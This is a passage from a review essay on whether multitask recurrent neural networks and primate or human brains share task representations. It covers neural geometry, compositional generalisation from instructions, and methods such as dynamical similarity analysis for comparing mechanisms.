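|---|---|---|
| Shape of the cue | abstract | not abstract |
| Rule | decodable, but not abstract until after the cue | abstract |
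| Current response | abstract | abstract |
| Previous response | not abstract | not abstract |
| Shattering dimensionality | higher | lower |
| Reaction time varied with | shape | rule |

The second monkey's neurons still carried some information about shape. A linear decoder couldn't separate all the rectangle conditions from all the square ones, but the researchers could tell the shapes apart when they compared conditions in pairs. The two populations therefore carried similar information in different arrangements.

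The monkeys' accuracy was almost identical (p = 0.93), so an ordinary analysis of behaviour wouldn't have suggested two strategies. The researchers examined reaction times by shape and by rule only after seeing the neural results. The differences were small, but they grouped the conditions the same way the neural geometry did. Electrode location doesn't seem to explain the difference between the monkeys. Some of the first monkey's neurons came from an area that the researchers didn't sample in the second, but decoding accuracies were similar when they used only the first monkey's neurons from the shared area.

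### Eighty networks on the same task

Fascianelli and colleagues then trained 80 recurrent networks on the task with reinforcement learning. Each had 100 recurrent units, which received the inputs through 100 other units with fixed random weights. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of their trials. Training stopped once a network completed at least 99 per cent of trials and got at least 90 per cent of those right, so they all performed about equally well.

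The networks took from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of trials to learn. Those that took longer tended to have a weaker code for shape relative to their code for the rule (correlation −0.52). Networks with a relatively strong code for shape also tended to have reaction times that depended more on shape than on the rule (0.35). The correlations were similar when the researchers used cross-condition generalisation instead of ordinary decoding (−0.48 and 0.39).

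The proposed explanation is that the fast networks were probably lazy. Shape was already easy to read from the inputs, and these networks learned the task without removing the shape information. The slow networks were probably rich and replaced the shape code with a rule code. On this account, the first monkey resembled a lazy network and the second a rich one.

The second monkey took longer to train because it tended to repeat its previous response. This agrees with the networks, but with only two monkeys, the order had a 50% chance of agreeing by luck. Nobody recorded the monkeys' neurons during training, so the idea that the second monkey's geometry changed more is untested. The researchers add that the order of the training trials could also lead to different strategies.

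Unlike the monkeys, the networks encoded the previous response strongly. Fascianelli and colleagues attribute this difference to the inputs, because each network received the previous response as a separate signal when the cue appeared, while a monkey had to remember it. Of the two example networks that most resembled the monkeys, one had the strongest shape signal of all 80 networks and the other had the strongest rule signal. Finding a network like each monkey among so many isn't surprising, so the correlations across all 80 are better evidence, though they are modest. The amount of training accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the relative strength of the two codes, and reaction times share about 12 per cent of their variation with it.

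Individuals don't always differ this much. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) compared fMRI patterns from 414 people and found that their representational geometries converged in higher-order cortex, even though their activity maps differed. This is compatible with the difference between the two monkeys, which a comparison of distance tables could miss. As in the three-neuron example, two codes can have perfectly correlated distance tables and still differ in what a linear readout can do.

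### How many tasks have the comparisons covered?

None of these studies tests a twenty-task network against a brain performing twenty tasks:

| Study | Tasks the networks performed | Tasks in the brain data |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 2 context-dependent decisions |
| *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* | 1, with 2 contexts | 1, with 2 contexts |
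| Fascianelli and colleagues | 1, with 2 rules | 1, with 2 rules |
| Ito and Murray | none | 26 |

Yang and colleagues' networks predict an FTV distribution for each of 190 pairs of tasks. The recordings from the frontal eye field tested the prediction for one pair.

Brain imaging in people can cover many more tasks than recordings from animals, because people can follow instructions. *Quantitative models reveal the organization of diverse cognitive functions in the brain* reports fMRI recordings of six people who did more than 100 tasks each. The tasks fell into six clusters based on the cortical patterns they evoked. The largest clusters were separate groups of visual, auditory and motor tasks, while others contained tasks involving language, introspection or memory.

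These clusters would be a poor test of a standard multitask network. Yang and colleagues' tasks all use the same two rings of stimulus inputs and the same ring of responses, so nothing in their network corresponds to the difference between hearing a voice and pressing a button. A fairer test would compare only tasks in the human battery that use the same senses and movements.

*Representations and decodability of diverse cognitive functions are preserved* used the same battery to compare brain regions with each other. The table of similarities between 103 tasks in the cerebral cortex correlated at 0.86 with the table for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with very different circuitry, and at 0.62 with the table for the regions beneath the cortex. A network whose table correlated with the cortex's at a similar level would therefore not necessarily resemble the cortex in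 particular.

A newer approach measures how tasks are related by training networks on the brain recordings themselves. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy*, used fMRI data from 23 task conditions in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. For each condition, they trained a transformer to fill in hidden parts of the recordings. They then froze the part of the network that encodes the signal and trained a new output stage on 1 per cent of the data from another condition. If $L_t(s)$ is the error on condition $t$ after transfer from condition $s$, and $L_t^{\text{full}}$ is the error of a network trained on all the training data for $t$, the distance from $s$ to $t$ is

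$$d_t(s) = \frac{L_t(s)}{L_t^{\text{full}}}.$$

A low value means that what the network learned from $s$ also helps with $t$. The values from $s$ to $t$ and from $t$ to $s$ can differ, unlike a correlation between activity patterns, and Xia and colleagues found that they did. The five motor conditions helped one another but helped little with most other conditions. When the researchers combined several source conditions, the result depended on which ones they chose as well as on how many.

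This method could show which tasks produce similar brain signals, but its networks, like Ito and Murray's, don't perform the tasks. Good transfer between two conditions could come from a shared computation, or from similar stimuli and movements that produce similar recorded signals.

Recent recordings from single neurons still cover few tasks. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, three macaques learned two or three new pairs of pictures and button presses in each session while researchers recorded from the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. The researchers call each pair a task, but they all have the same structure, so the recordings don't show how the brain organises tasks with different requirements.

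A closer comparison comes from Tafazoli and colleagues, who taught monkeys three overlapping tasks, two about colour and one about shape. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained to identify colour in one colour task also worked in the other, even though the monkeys had to respond differently. Information about each feature was weaker when only the other mattered, as in a rich network. The colour tasks shared a colour code less in the frontal eye field, the parietal cortex and the inferior temporal cortex (a visual area), although tasks shared a response code in all five recorded regions.

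The multitask networks would lead us to expect this kind of sharing, but it doesn't show that the cortex divides work among its neurons as those networks do. Researchers could test this by training networks on the same three tasks and comparing their FTV distributions with the monkeys' for all three pairs of tasks. The networks would need similar noise and a similar order of training, and would have to infer the current task from feedback, as the monkeys did.

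## Do shared representations let networks and brains perform new tasks?

Compositional generalisation means performing an untrained task by recombining parts learned in other tasks. A recurrent network given written instructions could do this, getting 83 per cent of trials right on untrained tasks. People also do it well, and fMRI patterns for a practised rule carry over to new tasks that use the rule. In monkeys, Tafazoli and colleagues found neural subspaces shared between three practised tasks, but didn't test whether the sharing helps the animals perform a new one.

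### Why a new task needs an abstract code

Suppose a task combines two rules. One is to choose either the stronger or the weaker of two stimuli, and the other is to attend to either modality 1 or modality 2. In an additive code, the activity for rules $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathbf{r}_{ij} = \mathbf{r}_0 + \mathbf{a}_i + \mathbf{b}_j.$$

The patterns for three of the four tasks then determine the fourth, by the same arithmetic as Yang and colleagues' composite rule inputs. This code is abstract because the step from "stronger" to "weaker" is the same in both modalities. But if each combination also has its own pattern, $\mathbf{q}_{ij}$, the other three tasks give no information about the missing one.

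As the number of rules grows, an additive code needs fewer independent parts relative to the number of tasks. Three kinds of rule with four options each make 64 tasks, but an additive code for them has only ten independent parts: a single baseline, plus three vectors for each kind of rule.

Only the rules have to add up in this way, and the network still has to combine them nonlinearly with the stimulus to respond correctly, as in the dot task. An abstract code for the rules isn't enough if the network can't apply the rules together.

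### Instructions in sentences

A one-hot rule input can't specify a new task for a network, because the weights from that input are untrained. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Reidar Riveland and Alexandre Pouget replaced the rule input with a sentence. A language model pretrained on ordinary text converted the sentence into numbers, and a trainable linear map reduced these to 64 inputs for a recurrent network of 256 units. The language model stayed fixed during training. Each task had 15 wordings for training and five for testing.

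The researchers trained networks on 45 of their 50 tasks, then measured accuracy the first time the networks encountered the other five. They repeated this until they had tested every task.

| Source of task information | What the source was trained on or contains | Accuracy on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated vector per task | nothing about how tasks are related | 39% |
| GPT-2 | predicting the next word | 57% |
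| List of words present | no word order or grammar | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL | predicting the next word | 68% |
| CLIP | matching pictures with captions | 68% |
| SBERT | judging how two sentences are logically related | 79% |
| SBERT, large version | the same | 83% |
| Hand-coded vectors | ten features that describe the tasks | 88% |

The 39 per cent isn't chance performance, since all the tasks share some requirements, such as not responding while the fixation signal is on. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so the table is weak evidence of what language models can do now. In this comparison, size mattered less than training on the meaning of whole sentences. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and the large SBERT about 300 million.

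To check that the networks used the instructions, Riveland and Pouget gave them the stimuli from one untrained task with the instruction for another. Accuracy fell most in the networks that had generalised best.

The geometry explains much of the difference between networks. One untrained task was to choose the weaker stimulus in modality 1. In the network with the large SBERT, the step from "stronger" to "weaker" had nearly the same direction in both modalities, and accuracy was 82 per cent. The network with GPT-2 XL had no clear axis for this distinction and got 6 per cent right. That was worse than the 22 per cent for unrelated vectors, presumably because the network often chose the stronger stimulus instead.

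Across untrained tasks, cross-condition generalisation correlated with accuracy at 0.61, accounting for about 37 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In the large SBERT, this abstract structure appeared gradually over the middle layers. In the weaker language models, it appeared mainly in the linear map, which had learned it from the 45 training tasks.

Single units also changed their responses according to the instructions. One unit's activity rose with the evidence for the first stimulus when the task was to choose the stronger stimulus, and fell with it when the task was to choose the weaker one. This happened even in the untrained task.

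The researchers also had one network write instructions for another. The first network worked out a task from feedback, then described it in words. The second network got 78 per cent of trials right on tasks it had not been trained on. When the researchers instead copied the first network's 64 input values into the second, it got only 28 per cent right. The two networks had the same design and skills but different weights, so those values had different effects in each.

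### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

In *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011) built 64 tasks by combining one rule from each of three kinds, with four rules of each kind. In "SWEET, SAME, LEFT INDEX", for example, participants read two words and pressed a button with the left index finger if both or neither named something sweet, or with the left middle finger if only one did. Fourteen people practised four of the tasks for two hours. In the scanner, they did these four and the other 60, with three trials of each new task, and were over 90 per cent accurate on the new ones.

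The researchers trained a classifier to identify the decision rule, such as SAME, from prefrontal activity during the practised tasks. It also identified the rule above chance in the new tasks. The classifier must have detected the decision rule itself, rather than the one semantic rule (such as SWEET) or the one response rule practised with it. Four out of five new tasks containing a given semantic or response rule used a different decision rule from the one it had been practised with, so a classifier relying on those rules would usually have been wrong.

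In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used a similar set of 64 tasks with coloured bars and tones. People were 87.7 per cent accurate on the four practised tasks and 84.2 per cent on the new ones, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They did slightly better on new tasks that shared two rules with a practised task (84.9 per cent) than on those that shared one (83.5 per cent).

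The researchers measured abstraction with the parallelism score. For two logic rules, such as BOTH and EITHER, 16 pairs of tasks differ only in which of the two applies, so the score is the average cosine between the 16 difference vectors. In regions where the score was significant, it averaged 0.22 for logic rules, 0.15 for sensory rules and 0.29 for motor rules. A cosine of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees, but noise lowers the cosine, and even perfectly parallel vectors would score 0.22 if the noise had about 3.5 times the variance of the signal. The score is therefore evidence of a consistent direction, but it doesn't measure how much of the code is specific to each combination of rules.

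Logic rules had parallel codes mainly in frontal and parietal regions, sensory rules in higher visual regions and regions that control visual attention, and motor rules in the sensory and motor cortex. The motor rule result is the least informative about task representations, because motor rules also affect which finger moves.

### What the networks had to practise first

Ito and colleagues then trained feedforward networks with two hidden layers on the same tasks. Some networks first learned simpler tasks that used one rule, such as matching each motor rule to its response, or two rules at once. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

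| Earlier training | All 64 tasks, without practice | New tasks, after practising four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 29 |
| One-rule tasks | 32 | 58 |
| Two-rule tasks | 71 | 87 |
| Both | 92 | – |

Networks with no earlier training learned the four practised tasks but were barely above chance on the others. This is unsurprising because each rule appeared in only one of the four. If BOTH always comes with RED and LEFT INDEX, a network can't learn which part of the correct behaviour belongs to which rule. People don't have this problem because they already know what the words mean.

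Networks trained only on one-rule tasks scored 32 per cent on the full tasks, so they also needed practice at using rules together. The full tasks themselves could provide that practice, as a network trained from scratch on 60 of them scored 96 per cent on the other four. But training from scratch took up to 4.2 times as many examples in total to match the accuracy of the network with both kinds of earlier training.

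In Ito and colleagues' networks, the parallelism score and accuracy rose together during the earlier training (correlation 0.88). They conclude that abstract representations directly helped the networks generalise, but two quantities that both increase with training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Adding one-rule tasks to two-rule tasks also raised accuracy from 71 to 92 per cent without significantly raising the parallelism score. Something other than parallel codes must have improved, perhaps how well the network applied the rules to the stimuli.

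Abstract codes appeared in the same order in the networks as in the cortex. Sensory rules were most abstract in the first layer, logic rules in the middle and motor rules towards the output. Many networks would probably show some of this order, because stimuli enter at one end and responses leave at the other.

### Single neurons in people following instructions

fMRI can't show whether single neurons add up rules in this way. Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, recorded from neurons in seven people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Each saw two pictures and answered according to three rules. The first set the category to look for (things that are alive or things that can fly), the second was a logical rule (AND, NAND, OR or NOR), and the third was a motor rule (left or right). Together, they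 made 16 combinations.

The patients practised four combinations in a tutorial. They were 92.6 per cent accurate on their first attempts at the other 12, no worse than the 91.2 per cent they achieved when the combinations were repeated, though they were slower the first time.

The analysis pooled 451 frontal neurons. While the second picture was on the screen, the category rule and the logical rule both had abstract codes. The neurons showed no code for the motor rule. All the frontal electrodes were in medial areas, so the recordings don't include the lateral prefrontal cortex that Cole and colleagues studied.

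Courellis asked whether this code takes its structure from language, and it seems to do so only in part. Most patients saw the logical rules phrased as counts, with OR as "more than zero" targets and NOR as "equal to zero". The code grouped OR with AND and NOR with NAND, whereas a code that followed the wording would group OR with NOR because both mention zero. Two target pictures satisfy OR and AND but neither NOR nor NAND, so the grouping follows what the rules require rather than the number in the instruction.

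One bilingual patient did a shorter version of the task in English and in Spanish, and the logical rules had the same arrangement in both languages. Courellis advises caution about this result because surgeons had removed large parts of both of the patient's frontal lobes.

Courellis's thesis doesn't yet show that an abstract code lets people perform a new combination. Only 12 of the 64 blocks in each session contained a combination for the first time, so the measured geometry comes mostly from repeats. The code could have become abstract after the patients had succeeded. Courellis also points out that reducing four logical rules to two groups in the analysis may have distorted the full geometry. Comparing the 12 first-time blocks with the later repeats would be a better test, but it would need more neurons.

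### Shared subspaces in monkeys

Tafazoli and colleagues taught their two monkeys these tasks:

| Task | Feature to judge | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | "Bunny": upper left; "tee": lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Red: upper right; green: lower left |
| C1 | Colour | Red: lower right; green: upper left |

C1 therefore combines the judgement from C2 with the response directions from S1. Decoders showed that the prefrontal cortex used these shared codes in sequence. During C1, a colour decoder trained on C2 detected the colour about 63 milliseconds before a response decoder trained on S1 detected the eye movement. On individual trials, the strength of the shared colour code also predicted the later strength of the response code, but only along the pair of directions that the current task used.

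In both colour tasks, red means a target on the right and green means one on the left, so a code for horizontal direction could look like a shared colour code. Controls for movement and two other findings argue against this explanation. The shared colour signal appeared well before the response signal, and a weak colour code carried over between C1 and S1, where colour doesn't determine the response.

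The monkeys received no cue indicating which task was in effect. Before each stimulus appeared, prefrontal activity carried a signal for the task the animal seemed to expect. When C1 returned after the monkeys had last used the shape rule, this signal shifted towards C1 over about 70 trials. Over the same trials, colour decoding in the shared subspace rose from 64 to 69 per cent, and shape decoding fell from 53 to 49 per cent. The colour code was stronger when the signal for C1 was stronger.

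This is close to what multitask networks do, because the expectation signal acts like a rule input and selects codes that other tasks also use. The fit is weaker in two respects. The networks' dynamical motifs are patterns of change over time, identified from fixed points, whereas the monkey results show shared codes for variables. Two tasks could represent colour along the same axis and still use different dynamics to turn it into a response. The shared colour code also doesn't explain all of the monkeys' improvement. When the previous task with the same responses had also been C1, performance still improved over the block, but the prefrontal colour code didn't get stronger.

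Osako and colleagues link sharing to performance more directly. In the medial prefrontal cortex of their mice, but not in the parietal cortex, greater overlap between the subspaces for two kinds of memory correlated with better performance. But the mice already knew the task, so this doesn't show that overlap helps with a new one.

### Finding the right combination without instructions

Some networks can also learn from feedback which parts to combine. The network in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* learned to respond towards a stimulus and, in a separate task, away from it, both without a memory delay. It also learned to respond towards a remembered stimulus. When it then had to respond away from a remembered stimulus, it reached about 83 per cent accuracy within 40 trials. Networks trained with three other methods reached only 53 to 64 per cent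 after 512 trials.

*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) goes further and leaves all the weights unchanged. Its model infers from a few examples which of its reusable modules a new task needs, and in what order. This inference resembles the monkeys' problem more closely than a rule input does. It also resembles how rats and people learned in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*. Both species found rules by testing one hypothesis after another instead of learning the correct action for every combination of cues.

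### Combinations that don't transfer

Good instructions can't make up for a skill the network hasn't learned. When Riveland and Pouget left four to six tasks from the same family out of training, performance fell from 88 to 72 per cent even in the network with hand-coded task features. The networks with SBERT did about as well, at 71 and 72 per cent, so the quality of the instructions probably didn't limit performance.

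All the instructed networks also did worse on the 30 of 50 tasks that required an "if" rule, such as responding to the first stimulus only if it is stronger than the second. The network with hand-coded features, which doesn't process language, did worse on these tasks too, but performance dropped more in most of the networks that used language. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the tasks themselves and part from understanding more complex sentences.

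A network may have little to reuse when tasks have little in common. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained networks on five tasks that involved choosing between offers. The networks used largely the same subspace for four of them. The fifth task presented the offers one after another, which required memory, and its subspace was nearly perpendicular to the others.

The choice and order of training examples matter for people too. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, people learned which places on a screen went with certain coloured shapes, then had to find the places for new combinations of colour and shape. Standard networks failed to generalise under some training conditions where people succeeded, but the researchers could adapt the networks to match people.

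Another approach, meta-learning, trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Courellis cites evidence that such networks can recombine parts much as people do. But Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* that recombining familiar parts isn't the same as composing them, and that these networks have systematic limits as a result.

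### Trained monkeys and instructed people

Much of the evidence about the lateral prefrontal cortex comes from monkeys that practised the same tasks for months. *The Target Selective Neural Response* questions how far these results apply to people in new situations, where this region may matter most.

Cole and colleagues suspected a difference between species because earlier studies suggested that the monkey prefrontal cortex forms a separate code for each combination of rules, whereas their own results suggested that people reuse the same rule codes. Tafazoli and colleagues' study weakens this contrast. Even after months of training, their monkeys used shared codes for colour and response across tasks. Badre accordingly treats the human and monkey studies as evidence for compositional codes in both species. The tests weren't equivalent, though, because the people were doing new tasks while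 the monkeys were switching between familiar ones.

Monkeys can succeed on a new problem the first time. In *Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex* (2026), macaques learned to trace figures by drawing all the strokes of one shape, then all those of a second, then all those of a third. They applied this order correctly on their first attempt at new figures, including harder ones. Neuroscience News describes a similar study in which monkeys combined familiar strokes into new drawings. The researchers recorded from eight brain regions and traced this ability to the ventral premotor cortex, which helps plan hand movements. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes a simpler case. Monkeys that had learned to choose a different goal on each trial applied the rule to another kind of problem.

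In all these cases, the animals learned the parts through long practice, much as Ito and colleagues' networks did, so they can show how a brain stores and selects familiar parts. Tafazoli and colleagues leave open whether shared codes also speed up the learning of new tasks. Researchers could test this by teaching monkeys S1 and C2 and then introducing C1, but the known parts wouldn't fully determine the correct responses. Researchers could tell a person which positions to keep from C2, but they couldn't tell a monkey. A monkey that kept the left–right positions would get every C1 trial right, while one that kept the up–down positions would get every trial wrong.

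Instructions can also create links that no practised task contains. In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* (Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues, 2019), people followed arbitrary rules such as "for coffee, press the red button". The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex had a distinct activity pattern for each rule from the first trial, mainly when people had to memorise the rules. Adding up familiar parts can't fully explain this ability. Someone who has to press red for coffee and blue for tea uses the same four parts as someone who has to do the reverse, so the brain must also represent which parts go together.

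## Does a matching geometry show a matching mechanism?

A matching geometry doesn't by itself show a matching mechanism, meaning the way that connections and changing activity turn a stimulus and a rule into a response. Networks that compute the same function can have very different geometries, and networks with the same average activity can work in different ways. Studies that compare networks with brains rely, often implicitly, on an argument like this:

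1. A trained network and a brain region arrange a task's conditions similarly in state space.
2. A system that worked differently would probably arrange them differently.
3. So the brain region probably works as the network does.

Noise and the choice of measure can undermine step 1, but the main weakness is step 2.

### The same function with a different geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed linear networks with two layers of weights, which compute $\mathbf{y} = W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x}$. Any invertible matrix $Q$ can go between the layers, as long as its inverse follows it:

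$$\mathbf{y} = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,\mathbf{x} = W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x}.$$

The hidden activity changes from $W_1\mathbf{x}$ to $QW_1\mathbf{x}$, but the new readout undoes the change. The distances between conditions stay the same if $Q$ only rotates the activity, but change if $Q$ stretches or shears it.

Suppose a network has to output two variables, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1. If its hidden activity is $(a, b)$, the four conditions form a square with a participation ratio of 2. Let $Q$ multiply the first unit's activity by 10 and the second's by 0.1. The square becomes a rectangle 20 long and 0.2 wide, and the participation ratio falls almost to 1. The new readout divides the first unit's activity by 10 and multiplies the second's by 10, so the outputs do not change.

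Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that arranged the hidden patterns for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. The network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. Networks with the same hidden activity can also compute different functions if their readouts differ.

This freedom affects the usual ways of comparing networks. The researchers changed networks' weights at random while keeping their performance perfect. If a network could keep information that its task didn't need, the correlation between its similarity table and another network's rose and fell unpredictably. Such a network was also good at predicting other networks' activity by linear regression, even the activity of networks that computed different functions. A model with a high-dimensional code may therefore predict cortical activity well simply because it has more signals to combine.

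The proofs cover only linear networks, but ReLU networks can also differ in geometry and still produce the same output. For example, adding hidden units with no outgoing connections changes the measured geometry but not the output.

### Which pressures determine the geometry?

Noise in the inputs doesn't single out one geometry, because its effect on the output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ leaves unchanged. The same is true of accuracy on new stimuli. Noise in the weights is different. The hidden activity multiplies any noise in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any noise in the input weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

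$$\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. In the example, a little independent noise in every weight causes about 50 times as much error with the rectangle as with the square.

Braun and colleagues showed that minimising this sum fixes all the distances between hidden patterns. Minimising the size of the weights also fixes them, but generally at different values. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different geometries if training favoured small weights in one and tolerance of weight noise in the other.

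The resemblance between frontal cortex and rich networks may have another explanation. Rich networks start with small weights, and gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. Biological synapses fluctuate, so the brain may need to tolerate weight noise. These two pressures could produce similar geometries even if the brain learns in a completely different way.

Different pressures can also lead to different mechanisms in recurrent networks. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studied linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights held the number along one persistent direction in activity space, much like a line attractor. The solutions with the least activity passed the number through a chain of directions and amplified it at each step, so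 activity stayed low until the answer was due.

These quiet solutions are very sensitive to noise. If $E_x$ is the total squared activity and $E_q$ measures how strongly noise inside the network affects the output, then

$$E_x E_q \geq \tau^2,$$

so a network can't make both very small. Without a penalty on noise sensitivity, the participation ratio of the activity stayed low even when the recurrent weights used many directions, because the strongly amplified activity near the end accounted for most of the variance. A low-dimensional recording is therefore compatible with either mechanism.

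### Thousands of networks on one task

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured how much trained networks differ from one another. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three binary inputs, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy inputs depending on the context. The networks varied in architecture (four types), units (tanh or ReLU), size and weight penalty.

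The researchers compared geometries by finding the weighted sums of each network's main activity directions that correlated most strongly between networks. The networks grouped by architecture and unit type, although all performed well. On the context task, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than trained tanh networks. A high similarity score can therefore reflect the type of unit more than what the network learned, so a comparison with the brain should include untrained networks as a baseline.

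The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, the networks had eight stable points, one for each combination of the three inputs, with unstable points between them. Activity moved between these points in nearly the same way in every architecture. In the context task, all the architectures approximated line attractors. The details depended on the unit type, and gated networks spread the running total over more directions. The method can't compare networks with different numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. These were less than 10 per cent of the total, but leaving them out slightly exaggerates the agreement.

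If nearly every network that learns a task has a certain feature, finding it in the cortex doesn't help us choose between those networks. Features that vary between networks, such as geometry, are more useful, but only if one network fits the cortex better than the others.

Other studies have found more variety in the mechanisms themselves. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings can reach qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) finds several internal structures for one task and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across many training runs.

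In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to find out what controls this variety. Harder tasks, such as those with more inputs to remember at once, made the networks' dynamics more alike but their recurrent weights less alike. Richer learning had the same effect. Increasing the network size or constraining the weights made both the dynamics and the weights more alike.

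This result somewhat supports the argument. If only a few mechanisms can perform a demanding set of tasks, a brain and a network that both perform it are more likely to share one, so a set of twenty tasks may be a better basis for comparison than a single task. But these were all tanh networks trained by the same method, so the study measured the variety of solutions that gradient descent normally produces, not the full range that could work. In their earlier study, Qian and Pehlevan had to penalise similarity to ordinary networks to find solutions that held information in memory without fixed points.

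### Comparing dynamics

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues give the clearest counterexample to step 2 in *Beyond Geometry*. They simulated three ways of making a decision from noisy evidence. In one, activity moved to either of two stable states. In another, a line attractor stored the running total of the evidence, and in the third, the total gradually leaked away. They chose inputs that made the average trajectories look the same in all three. Comparing the trajectories' shapes couldn't reliably tell the models apart, but dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) identified them almost perfectly, using the variation between individual noisy trials.

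DSA has three steps:

1. Describe each moment by the current activity together with the activity at several earlier moments.
2. For each system, find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next description from the current one.
3. Rotate or reflect one system's matrix to fit the other's as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference:

$$d = \min_C \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert.$$

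Two systems can be a small distance apart and still differ in a way that matters for the task. Suppose one system's activity shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step along one axis and to 0.5 along the other. If a second system does the same with the axes swapped, the distance between them is 0. If the second system's factor of 0.9 is changed to 1, the distance is only 0.1, but the second system can now hold a memory indefinitely, while the first loses almost 90 per cent of it in 20 steps.

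When 240 networks trained to remember three binary inputs were compared by their geometry, they grouped by architecture. When they were compared by dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), the distances between networks were close to zero and the architectures mixed together, as expected if the networks shared their fixed-point structure.

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested whether DSA detects shared motifs. They trained one group of networks freely on a combined task. They first trained other groups on some or all of its three component tasks, and in most of these groups they then froze all but the input weights before training on the combined task. Based on Driscoll and colleagues' results, the researchers expected networks pretrained on all the components to be most similar to the freely trained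 ones, followed by those pretrained on some, then untrained networks.

DSA produced this order, but centred kernel alignment and Procrustes analysis, which compare the shapes of trajectories, did not. However, DSA didn't distinguish between networks that had practised different numbers of components, unless they had practised all or none. Its distances explained only 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences between networks. On simulated attractors, where the correct answer was known, its advantage was very slight. The study included no brain recordings.

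Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object to the rotation step. Two systems have the same dynamics if relabelling the states of one gives the states of the other at every step, and a rotation is only one kind of relabelling. DSA failed to recognise simple systems after the researchers smoothly stretched their state space. It can also wrongly match systems that no relabelling makes equivalent, because a rotation can sometimes align their matrices. The researchers' alternative method searches through a set of candidate relabellings. It succeeded in their tests, but each set included the correct relabelling, and nobody has such a set for the cortex.

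Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, learn a nonlinear relabelling directly from two models, and have applied the method to networks fitted to human fMRI. The result depends on whether the fitted networks have the right dynamics. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, warn that even near-perfect reconstruction of the recorded activity doesn't show that they do. If the inputs to a region are unknown, a model can fit the activity by inferring inputs that drive it from moment to moment, without any recurrent dynamics of its own. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that standard DSA ignores inputs, so it can rate similar systems as different when their inputs differ.

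DSA also can't show where the dynamics come from. It uses earlier moments to reconstruct a whole system from measurements of only a part. This helps when few neurons are recorded, but it also means that a brain area that only receives a copy of another area's activity could match the network as well as the area that generates it.

### How training and design can create or hide a match

A network trained on correct outputs and a monkey trained with rewards could learn the same mechanism but keep different amounts of irrelevant information, which would make their geometries differ. Interleaving the tasks can also make geometries differ despite a shared mechanism, and may have done so when Yang and colleagues compared their networks with the frontal eye field.

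An explicit rule input can create a match that has little to do with control. The input shifts the network's activity differently for each task, and a visible cue can do the same in the cortex, so both could separate the tasks simply because both represent the cue. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several cues for each rule, as Fascianelli and colleagues did, or by analysing activity when no cue is visible, as Bernardi and colleagues did. When an animal has to infer the rule, its uncertainty may instead obscure a task code that it shares with the network.

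A standard multitask network uses one population for everything from receiving the stimulus to producing the response, while the brain divides this work between areas. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) treats geometry and modularity as separate kinds of structure, so a match in one doesn't imply a match in the other. Comparing the prefrontal cortex with a whole network could hide a resemblance between the cortex and some of the network's units. Searching for the units that fit best could produce a match by chance, so researchers would need to test the same units on new data.

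### Changing the activity

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four questions about a neural signal: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful, whether the information is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. Decoding and geometric analysis can help answer the first three, but to answer the fourth, researchers have to change the signal and observe the effect.

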